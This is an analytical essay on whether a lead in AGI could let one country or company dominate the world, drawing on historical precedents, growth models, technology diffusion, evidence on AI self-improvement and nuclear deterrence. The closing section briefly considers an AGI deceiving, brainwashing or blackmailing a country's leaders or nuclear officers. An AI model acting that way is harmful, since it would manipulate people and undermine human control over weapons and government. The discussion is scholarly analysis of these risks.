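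Hoffman assumes that armies improve their weapons and tactics by using them, so heavy spending on frequent wars leads to better technology. European rulers were similar in strength, could raise large sums, relied on gunpowder and copied each other quickly. China was far larger than most of its neighbours, and early guns did little against its most dangerous enemies, who were nomads. In Japan the fighting largely stopped once the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country. Indian rulers in the eighteenth century fought constantly and bought the latest arms, but raising revenue was politically harder for them, and most innovations still came from Europe.

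The model explains frequent, expensive war better than it explains conquest. Hoffman counts training, supply and administration as part of gunpowder technology, a definition so broad that almost any European victory can count in his favour. The defeats are more informative. The Spanish and Portuguese failed to conquer the Angolan kingdom of Ndongo, and tropical disease kept most Europeans out of Africa until the nineteenth century, when they had quinine and steamboats as well as better guns. Hoffman also thinks the outcome could easily have been different. He suggests that China might have conquered the world if the Mongols had not subjugated it and Charlemagne's heirs had not fought each other.

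Europe's lead lasted for centuries because rivals could buy cannon more easily than they could copy the taxes and organisation behind them. Japan copied the whole system after 1868 and defeated Russia in 1905. But most colonies gained independence without catching up, so a large technological lead was not enough to keep an empire. India had nothing like Britain's navy in 1947, yet Britain left because the Second World War had exhausted it and Indians had made their country too costly to govern.

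### Britain, China and the Opium War

The Great Divergence is economic historians' name for the income gap that opened between industrialising countries and the rest of the world. In *Why Europe?*, Hoffman (2026) traces its start to eighteenth-century Britain, where new spinning machines cut the price of cotton yarn by 93 per cent between 1785 and 1825. He credits secure property rights, farms productive enough to feed large cities, skilled workers and the ideas of the Scientific Revolution, and rejects slavery and colonialism as causes. Kenneth Pomeranz, who popularised the phrase in *The Great Divergence* (2000), gave much more weight to conveniently located coal and to land in the Americas. If Pomeranz is right, Britain needed an empire's resources to get the full benefit of its machines.

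Britain never came close to outproducing the rest of the world. The economic historian Angus Maddison put its share of world output at about 5 per cent in 1820 and 9 per cent in 1870, compared with 33 and 17 per cent for China. Britain did overtake China in manufacturing. Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from 4 per cent in 1800 to 23 per cent in 1880, while China's fell from 33 to 12 per cent. These estimates are rough, especially for China, but no plausible correction would make Britain the larger economy in 1839, when the two countries went to war.

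The First Opium War began after Chinese officials confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium from British merchants. Britain sent a force that eventually reached about 20,000 soldiers and sailors, against an empire of some 400 million people. Steamers could tow warships up rivers against wind and current. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, cutting the main grain route to Beijing. The next month the emperor's representatives signed a treaty under which China ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid 21 million silver dollars.

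Britain therefore won with an economy several times smaller than China's, because it could concentrate its advantage on a few rivers and ports. It did not go on to govern China, and its army was too small to do so. In Krasner's terms, China kept its international legal sovereignty but lost part of its Westphalian sovereignty, because the treaties fixed its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a review of Hoffman's book, Turchin cites the two Opium Wars as evidence that even uncolonised countries were not truly independent.

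How quickly countries caught up with Britain depended heavily on whether their governments could organise the effort. The other industrialising countries caught up by importing British machines, hiring British mechanics and training their own. By 1900 the United States manufactured more than Britain. China took much longer. Its government began building modern arsenals and shipyards in the 1860s, but it had just fought the Taiping rebellion, which killed at least 20 million people, and it lost a war to Japan in 1895. Foreigners kept most of their legal privileges in China until 1943.

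### The White House analogy

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, asks whether AI will cause a second divergence. It compares countries on investment in AI, the performance of their models and how much people use them. It generally finds the United States first, China second and the European Union third.

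The gap is widest in investment. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for China. The Chinese figure excludes state spending on AI, which the Council puts at about $56 billion in 2025. The Council's figure for the American share of AI computing capacity nearly matches Segal's, but the underlying database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity.

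The lead looks much smaller in performance and use. The Council quotes a Microsoft estimate that seven countries have models among the top 200, and that the last, Israel, is 11 months behind the United States. Americans account for only 19 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all AI use in 2024, but low-income countries for less than 1 per cent, partly because many people there lack electricity. A divergence like that of the nineteenth century looks more plausible between the poorest countries and everyone else than between the United States and its main rivals.

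The Council collects forecasts that AI will raise GDP by between about 1 per cent and 45 per cent over ten years. The economist Robin Hanson estimates growth of 45 per cent *a year* if machines could do every human job, but the Council leaves AGI outside its analysis. It reports that AI investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and suggests that this rules out the lowest forecasts. But spending on data centres adds to GDP when it happens, whether or not the data centres later raise productivity.

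The Council of Economic Advisers also has an interest in the answer. It works for an administration whose stated goal is American dominance in AI, and its report credits that administration's tax, energy and deregulation policies with supporting the goal. It notes that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown more than twice as fast as the G7 countries since late 2022, but most of that growth came before the partnership existed. The figures on investment and computing are useful, but they mostly measure what countries have put into AI. The Great Divergence was a gap in what people earned and what states could do, and the Council has no comparable measure for AI yet.

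### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the monopoly from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. This was a qualitatively greater military lead than Cortés ever had, yet it did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union or even prevent a Soviet challenge. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June.

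One reason is that the Americans had very few bombs. The Past's *The ultimate arms race* gives the stockpile as 9 at the end of 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948. It reached 299 only in the summer of 1950, after the monopoly had ended. American planners thought they needed about 400, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), and President Truman did not learn how few there were until 1947. The air force also had few crews and aircraft able to deliver the bombs, while the Soviet army was large enough to threaten western Europe.

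The Americans were also unsure how long their monopoly would last. Stanford University Press' *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* records that most experts correctly expected a Soviet bomb within four or five years. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, both guessed around twenty. A government that accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to hurry. Soviet scientists caught up through a huge national effort and stolen designs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed them details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki.

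Political restraint also mattered, though historians disagree about how much. Quester's *Nuclear monopoly* sets out the case for a preventive war in those years, fought with crude atomic bombs to avoid a later war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. It questions the common assumption that Americans would never have considered this. Gentile, writing on air force planning, finds that the idea was widespread after 1945. Its supporters tended to speak cryptically because it conflicted with a strong American ideal of never striking first. That ideal was never fully tested, since a preventive war might not have worked with a stockpile this small.

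### Where AGI fits

AGI would have something in common with each of these cases, but it would also differ from each in ways that could matter more.

| Case | What AGI would share | What AGI would not share |
|---|---|---|
| Conquistadors | A small group might win through better planning and by recruiting allies | Governments have years of warning and AI systems of their own |
| European empires | Rivals of similar strength spend heavily and improve by use | Europe's lead grew over centuries, and rivals could not download it |
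| Britain and China | One technology cheapens many goods and also improves weapons | Software spreads faster than factories, though chips and power plants do not |
| Nuclear monopoly | Scarce inputs, spying, and doubt about how far behind rivals are | A bomb can destroy but cannot govern, manufacture or do research |

The last difference is probably the most important. In every case, the need for people other than the inventors limited what the lead could achieve. Cortés needed tens of thousands of native soldiers. Britain could defeat China but could not staff a government for it, and the East India Company ruled India with mostly Indian troops. The United States could have ruined Soviet cities with its bombs but would have needed an army to occupy them. If AGI could supply the soldiers, officials and workers, these cases would understate what a leader could do. If the leader still needed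 people for those jobs, it would face the same constraint, and a rival could win those people over.

The length of the lead matters too. The United States could not turn a few atomic bombs into control in four years, partly because production was slow. An 11-month lead in AI is much shorter, but if research ran at ten times its present speed, 11 months would bring about nine years of progress at today's pace. A follower that had not sped up as well would have a lot to copy. The leader would still have to turn that research into working equipment within the 11 months.

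### Choosing cases by how they ended

These cases are famous because of their outcomes, so they are a poor guide to how often a lead produces domination. The Spanish also had several failures, although Kokotajlo, in considering this objection, argued that they had few and that three such conquests by men from one small region within a single generation could not be luck. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and four survivors reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, so he had the same weapons and had helped topple an empire. He led some 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States from 1539 and conquered nothing. About half of them died, including de Soto. He had found no single ruler whose capture would have given him control of a whole country.

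Other large leads also brought little lasting advantage. Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He took the biggest fleets in the world as far as East Africa, but the Ming court then stopped the voyages. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed every other afloat, in 1906, but Germany had a comparable ship in service within about three years.

The conquistadors, the European empires and the Opium War all belong to a single process of European expansion, so they are closer to one observation than to three. A fair test would list every large technological lead and count how many ended in domination. Without such a count, the conquistadors are evidence that a small force with a modest lead can bring down an empire, but not that it is likely to.

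## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world

The leading powers of the past gained control by force or the threat of it. A country could also dominate peacefully if its economy grew so much faster than the others that they ended up with a tiny share of world output.

The argument starts from a feedback loop. Today, a country that invests more gets more machines, but it still needs people to run them, and spending more does not quickly add people. If AGI and capable robots could do nearly all work, a country could buy labour by building chips, power stations and robots. The added labour would raise output, which would pay for still more labour.

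A slower version of this loop ran for most of human history. Better farming fed more people, who had more ideas, including ideas about farming. Davidson (2021) uses this loop in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* to explain why growth in world output has sped up over the past 10,000 years. The loop weakened once richer families began to have fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. With AI labour, more output would again lead to more workers. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder that published Davidson's report, adds that a larger world economy has more capacity to innovate, and so might double faster.

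### Research and robots

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine the research half of the loop in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Their estimate that a century of progress in a decade needs about 600 times as much research effort comes from a standard equation in growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so ten times the effort yields only about 5.6 times the progress. β is set at 2.4 because discoveries get harder, so doubling the level of technology makes further progress about five times slower for the same effort. Speeding up progress tenfold then requires an immediate 21.5-fold rise in effort. To keep up that pace for ten years, effort must also grow by 40 per cent each year, or about 29-fold over the decade. In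 total, effort must rise roughly 620-fold.

The answer changes if thinking cannot easily replace equipment and experiments. If physical inputs account for 30 per cent of research and do not grow, the initial rise in thinking must be 80-fold, still far less than the ten-million-fold rise in the conservative case.

Some steps in research have to happen one after another, so each extra batch of researchers may find less to do in parallel. In a more pessimistic version of the model, progress therefore rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort then raises annual productivity growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent, only a little more than the tenfold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse need for their argument. They concede that on this assumption the case "no longer seems clear", especially if discoveries also get harder. They put this in a footnote, although there is little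 evidence about which version is right, because research effort has never grown on anything like this scale.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster research would lead to more goods through an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Twice as many factories would make twice as many goods, and better technology would raise output further. They expect a fairly gradual start because people would have to build the first generation of robots.

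### A head start that grows

Tom Davidson applied this idea to competition between countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. Under superexponential growth, where the growth rate itself keeps rising, the larger economy can pull away. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

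Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k sets the strength of the feedback. The equation follows from assuming that a country's growth rate is always k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Take two countries with starting outputs of 2 and 1, and set k at 0.02.

| Year | Output of larger country | Output of smaller country | Ratio | Growth rates at that moment |
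|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 4% and 2% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 to 1 | 20% and 3.3% |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 26 to 1 | 100% and 3.8% |

The smaller country nearly doubles its output in 24 years but still becomes insignificant next to the larger one. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 25, so the equation must fail before then, as growth runs into physical limits.

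The smaller country also stays exactly 25 years behind. It reaches an output of 2, where its rival began, in year 25. The gap in output grows because 25 years of growth adds an ever larger amount. Davidson gives a similar example. A country whose output is 50 per cent larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If both economies eventually double every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times larger. He thinks growth that fast is plausible, and that factories and AI labour might one day double within weeks.

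The result depends heavily on how strongly growth responds to size. Suppose the growth rate rises with the square root of output instead of output itself, with the smaller country again starting at 2 per cent. Growth is still superexponential, but after 24 years the larger country's output is 2.6 times the smaller's instead of 26 times, and it does not approach infinity until around year 70. Seventy years would give other countries much more time to copy the leader, form alliances or go to war.

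### Trade and the threshold of half

Davidson's equation treats each country as a closed economy. If the United States and Britain trade freely, the relevant size is that of their combined economy, because each benefits from the other's machines and ideas. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the countries producing the other 75 per cent would outgrow it.

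Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. A country above that threshold could refuse to trade and still pull ahead, so it could demand favourable trading terms. Davidson assumes that everyone gets the new technology at the same time. A country with much better AI could outgrow the rest from a starting share of less than half.

The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and Davidson thinks the United States could come to do so alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he considers what a similar rise would mean for America. Eight times America's current 25 per cent would be an impossible 200 per cent, so he multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's instead. That ratio would rise from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, giving America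 73 per cent of the total (Davidson gives 72 per cent in a note and about 70 in the main text). For China, which produces about 20 per cent, the same method turns 1 to 4 into 8 to 4, or two-thirds of the total.

The factor of eight is doubtful. Maddison's estimates put Britain's share of world output at about 1 per cent in 1500, 3 per cent in 1700 and 9 per cent in 1870. The rise is eightfold only if measured from 1500, long before useful steam engines existed. From 1700 it is about threefold, and a similar rise would take the United States to roughly half of world output. From 1820 it is less than twofold, which would leave the American share below 40 per cent.

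British growth was also slow by modern standards. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry estimates growth per person at 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870, and finds that Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy seldom shrank. British history therefore provides little support for an American share of 70 per cent, though it does not rule it out, since AGI might be a far more powerful technology than steam.

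### Chips from abroad

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build, and on many other steps spread across several countries. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build more of these machines.

Davidson replies that the loss might be brief. He imagines that every country's output falls to a third when trade stops. A country that had more than half of the total would still have more than half, and if its economy were doubling every year, it would return to its earlier output in about 19 months. The leading country might also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a better deal.

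This works only if all sides lose about the same share of their output. Suppose the United States had 60 per cent of world output and lost two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world lost only one-third. The American share would fall to 43 per cent, and the rest of the world could outgrow the United States. Which side lost more would depend on who controlled the goods that were hardest to replace. ASML or the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could also demand a large share of the profits, or work with the leading country's closest rival.

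### Copying the leader

Davidson finds the objection from technological diffusion much more convincing. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting methods that already existed. Davidson's AI example is o1, an OpenAI model that got better answers by spending longer on each problem. He thinks merely announcing it, with a graph of the results, made it much easier for others to build something similar. Rivals can also train models on the answers of any system they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

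If the United States kept its AI from foreign companies, it would forgo a lot of income. AI would supply the thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are outside the United States. An American company would therefore profit by selling its AI to a German manufacturer, which would use it to redesign its factories and build robots in Germany. Those robots would then build more robots there. If several American companies competed for the contract, the German firm might keep most of the gain.

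Each such sale would make both sides richer while reducing the American share of the total. Similarly, an economics paper summarised in Slashdot's *Accommodating Emerging Giants in the Global Economy* finds that falling trade barriers between 1960 and 2020 reduced the American share of world GDP but left Americans better off. Growth in Japan and China did the same.

A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to keep blocking thousands of profitable sales. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might do this. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would act together against authoritarian countries, extending the export controls they already place on AI chips. He is unsure whether diffusion would stop the United States, or a bloc it led, from reaching 90 per cent of world output.

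Copying might also be too slow to help. Engineers often need months to take a product apart, understand it and adapt their own factories. If the leader's technology were advancing a hundred times faster than technology does today, the product would be obsolete before they finished copying it. A follower with good AI of its own could work much faster, and copying should usually remain easier than inventing. A country that can neither build nor rent AI close to the best is most at risk of falling behind.

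### The problem of precedent

Davidson's last objection is that the winning bloc could itself split. If 100 people each controlled 1 per cent of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Twenty-six of the winners could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

He doubts it would prevent a bloc from forming. Members might share an ideology that no smaller faction could replace, or use AI to make binding promises not to split. A single country is less likely to split, since its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

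The first of these replies is the weakest. Democracies share an ideology but have still imposed tariffs on each other, and a member with 30 per cent of world output would have reason to fear one with 51 per cent. That fear might lead it to keep trading with outsiders, which would make diffusion harder to stop.

### Sunlight and a single company

One country's lead on Earth would probably be temporary. Once it reached the limits of what technology can do, its growth would slow and others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leading country could make its lead permanent by taking resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected most of the rest would have an economy that no rival on Earth could match.

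Expanding into space might not help a country get ahead. A country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, especially if others saw the stakes and acted to stop it from claiming more. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, though it is hard to see who would enforce that against a state with most of the world's industry.

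Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its own research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would then have to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world combined. Davidson estimates the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output.

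If the company starts with $1 trillion of capital that can double every month, and it keeps its monopoly for another nine months, its capital grows to $1 trillion × 2⁹, or $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has.

The starting sum is large but conceivable. The five largest cloud-computing companies will together spend an estimated $1.09 trillion on capital in 2027, up from about $380 billion in 2025, according to an economic paper described in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. Most of that money will go to data centres, which cannot build copies of themselves.

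Monthly doubling is much less plausible. Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. He later added that the company might have AI well beyond AGI by then, which made faster doubling more plausible to him. He still considers the scenario unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene against a company whose factories could be converted to make weapons.

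### How quickly the technology spreads

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies how earlier technologies spread. He argues that the country that benefits most from a general-purpose technology, such as machinery, electricity or computing, is the one that spreads it most widely through its economy. The benefits come slowly, as firms in many industries learn to use the technology. Ding therefore disputes the common view that countries rise by inventing and dominating new industries.

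Ding credits Britain's early lead to its many mechanics, who could install and adapt machines across different trades. Germany was ahead in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers and gained more from machine tools. In the 1980s Japan led the world in consumer electronics, yet American firms made wider use of computers.

This history suggests that the first country to build AGI would not automatically pull ahead. But in Ding's cases one country still benefited more than the rest, so one could still pull ahead later. His explanation also depends on human skills, which take decades to build. An AI system that could redesign a factory and train its managers would supply some of those skills itself, so it might spread much faster than electricity did.

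AI developers have stayed fairly close together so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best closed model 3.3 per cent ahead of the best open one in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. Its figures come from a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and Alibaba's 1,449, which means voters would prefer the American model about 58 per cent of the time. According to Quartz, Stanford concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed. But votes on ordinary answers may not reveal a lead in harder work such as research.

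A four-month lag matters very little at present, but it would matter more if economies grew much faster. A country four months ahead would have an economy 26 per cent larger than its follower's if output doubled every year, and 16 times as large if output doubled every month.

### The countries furthest behind

A country can also have access to a model without using it much to produce things. Anthropic compared each country's use of its Claude models with its working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times the level expected for its working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Use rose strongly with income, though the data cover only one company's product.

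Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) works out what such delays could cost. In 1800 income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's, and today it is about 25 times. The essay models an economy as a long list of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

As machines do a larger share of tasks, output depends more on machines, which a country can accumulate, and less on people, so growth speeds up. Poor countries follow the same path some years later.

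The delay arises largely because automation is worth less where wages are low. In the essay's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but loses $48,000 a year if it replaces one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who earns $2,000. Employers in Lilongwe will wait until robots are much cheaper. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026), the essay's technical note, shows how falling machine costs produce a fixed lag. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the lag is about ten years.

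In the central case, growth in the leading economies rises over 15 years to 18 per cent a year, and poor countries follow ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the poor countries is about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag. They still become much richer than they are today.

The gap is this large mostly because of the 18 per cent figure, which assumes that machines eventually do every task, including physical ones. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of roughly 5 per cent a year in 2050 even if AI advanced rapidly. If growth rose only from 2 to 5 per cent, a ten-year lag would leave poor countries about a quarter poorer than with no lag. But it may be too optimistic to assume that they follow the same path, since many countries have still not finished adopting electricity.

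Whether the gap would last is uncertain. Coefficient Giving describes one future in which growth stays high everywhere and the gap becomes permanent, and another in which the boost from AI fades in the leading countries first and the others catch up. The gap could open with much less coordination than Davidson's trading bloc requires, because nobody has to exclude poor countries.

### Has research begun to accelerate?

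All these scenarios depend on AI greatly speeding up research or production. The clearest evidence so far comes from AI companies' own research, most of it reported by the companies themselves.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a paper on how far Claude had taken over the work of building its successors. Press reports put Claude's share of the company's new code at 80 per cent or more. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people had become the bottleneck because they could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures from the same paper: the trend stalls, people keep directing increasingly productive AI, or AI improves itself without them. Anthropic thought a stall unlikely and saw itself in the second future, in which a company of 100 people might do the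 work of 10,000 or more.

In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. That month it also reported no sustained doubling in the speed of its research.

These findings are compatible. If a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. Research speeds up dramatically only when very little of the slow work is left.

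Faster research would also have to speed up later research enough to keep the acceleration going. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next photocopier a little faster, but the effect faded almost at once.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure this feedback. In this loop, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. Economists express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1 per cent change in another. If, for example, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes a model 0.5 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent more capable model finds improvements 0.8 per cent faster, the strength of the loop is 0.5 × 0.8, or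 0.4.

Existing discoveries also affect how easy it is to make new ones. If that effect is 0.3, the total is 0.7. Without extra people or computing power, progress accelerates only if the total is more than one, so in this example it would gradually slow.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI research would cross this line if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, made the research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 per cent since companies introduced AI coding agents, and they find evidence that it is rising. The estimate rests partly on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. A shortage of computing power, good data or human judgement could also weaken the loop as AI improves.

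*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar test, modelled on the reproduction number of a disease. If each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, progress amplifies itself. An AI system could reach this threshold before anyone noticed faster progress, and progress could also be fast below it, for instance because companies were buying more chips. The speed of recent progress is therefore not enough to show whether AI has begun to drive its own improvement.

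Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at other work. That would be enough for rapid progress on tests of AI research, but Davidson's argument depends on AI that can run mines, factories and power stations.

### Why many economists expect modest growth

Most economists who study growth expect far less from AI. Windfall Trust cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over a decade. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) discusses a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who project that output will be only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that any explosion in growth will become detectable some time after 2100.

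Jones and Tonetti attribute this to "weak links" in production. Most products take many different tasks to make, and the slowest ones limit output. If software became free, a builder would still need concrete, permits and people on the site. In past automation, machines took over one task after another, but the remaining tasks still limited total output.

Davidson's scenario has no weak links left, because AI and robots can do physical as well as mental work. The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because many economists are estimating the effect of AI that automates some tasks, while Davidson starts from AI that automates nearly all of them. They disagree mainly about whether the last tasks will remain hard to automate for decades, which depends more on robots, construction and regulation than on how well AI writes code.

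GDP might also be a poor guide to which country is pulling ahead. In the introduction to *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that technological progress could speed up enormously without much change in real GDP growth. One reason output and GDP shares can diverge is that goods become cheap as they become abundant. American farms produce far more than they did in 1900, yet farming now accounts for less than 1 per cent of American GDP. Similarly, a country that made most of the world's robots might have a modest share of world GDP if robots became very cheap. Its share of the world's chips, electricity and factories would be a better guide to what it could do to its rivals.

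## Military advantage, nuclear weapons and preventive war

A country could own most of the world's robots and still be unable to coerce a rival that can destroy its cities. Nine states have nuclear weapons. As long as those weapons deter attack, a lead in AGI will not let one great power conquer another. But the race for AGI could start a war if nuclear deterrence fails, or if leaders fear that it will.

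### The case for a decisive lead

Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a few years in superintelligence would be militarily decisive. He compared it to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with far better sensors and guided weapons destroyed some 3,000 Iraqi tanks in six weeks and lost a few dozen of its own.

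Aschenbrenner thought such a lead would also be effective against nuclear-armed states. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers that are hard to track today, and swarms of tiny drones might cross a border and sabotage missiles before launch. Automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile a rival could fire. He wanted the United States to gain this lead first.

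In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang suggest that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. But they do not expect any state to gain such a monopoly easily, because rivals would see the danger and sabotage the leading state's AI projects.

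The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition spent months assembling well over half a million troops nearby, then stopped short of Baghdad. In 2003 the United States took Baghdad in about three weeks, but then spent years struggling to control the country.

### Why cities would stay vulnerable

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not undo the main effect of nuclear weapons. In earlier wars, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the greatest harm on the population that army protected. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield.

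Fearon argues that North Korea's nuclear warheads now protect it from invasion, however rich its enemies become. Its economy is tiny, and its population is less than half of South Korea's and 7 per cent of America's. Before 1945, a country like that would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a great power. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares crises between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as a ruler fighting for survival probably does.

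North Korea is an imperfect example of nuclear weapons deterring invasion, because nobody invaded it between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006. It had a defence treaty with China for most of that time, and Fearon himself notes that Seoul is close enough to the North to be dangerously exposed to conventional missiles.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's warheads in one attack or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A disarming attack would have to find and hit every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store at about the same time. Suppose the rival keeps 100 warheads in separate places and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. For a 90 per cent chance, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance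 of destroying each warhead.

Fearon's more basic objection is that nobody could know whether the true figure was 99 or 99.9 per cent, because nobody can rehearse such an attack on a real enemy. AGI could run better simulations, but they would still rest on guesses about where the enemy had hidden its weapons and how well thousands of pieces of equipment would work together. The defender could also add decoys. Fearon draws here on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that picking out the real targets from a mass of sensor readings may be impossible for any computer.

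A perfect defence looks even harder to build. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and warheads can be delivered by other means. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. A state that lost confidence in its missiles could smuggle small warheads into an enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. If AGI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake respectively.

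Some of these countermeasures would themselves be dangerous. A government would find it harder to guard a warhead hidden abroad than one in a silo, and could not recall a missile programmed to need no further instructions. Fearon accepts that states might take such risks to restore their deterrent. Nuclear deterrence could therefore survive AGI, but with a higher risk of nuclear accidents.

### Where the reply is weakest

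Fearon concedes that he is not sure what anyone could do about an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, or the people who control its nuclear weapons. He considers mass mind control fanciful, and adds that if it existed, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five worst problems.

An attacker might do a great deal of damage with less, by deceiving a president for an hour during a crisis or recruiting a few well-placed officers. Spies and con artists already manage this occasionally. It is unclear how much better a machine could be, and Fearon's arguments about sensors and untested equipment do not help answer that question.

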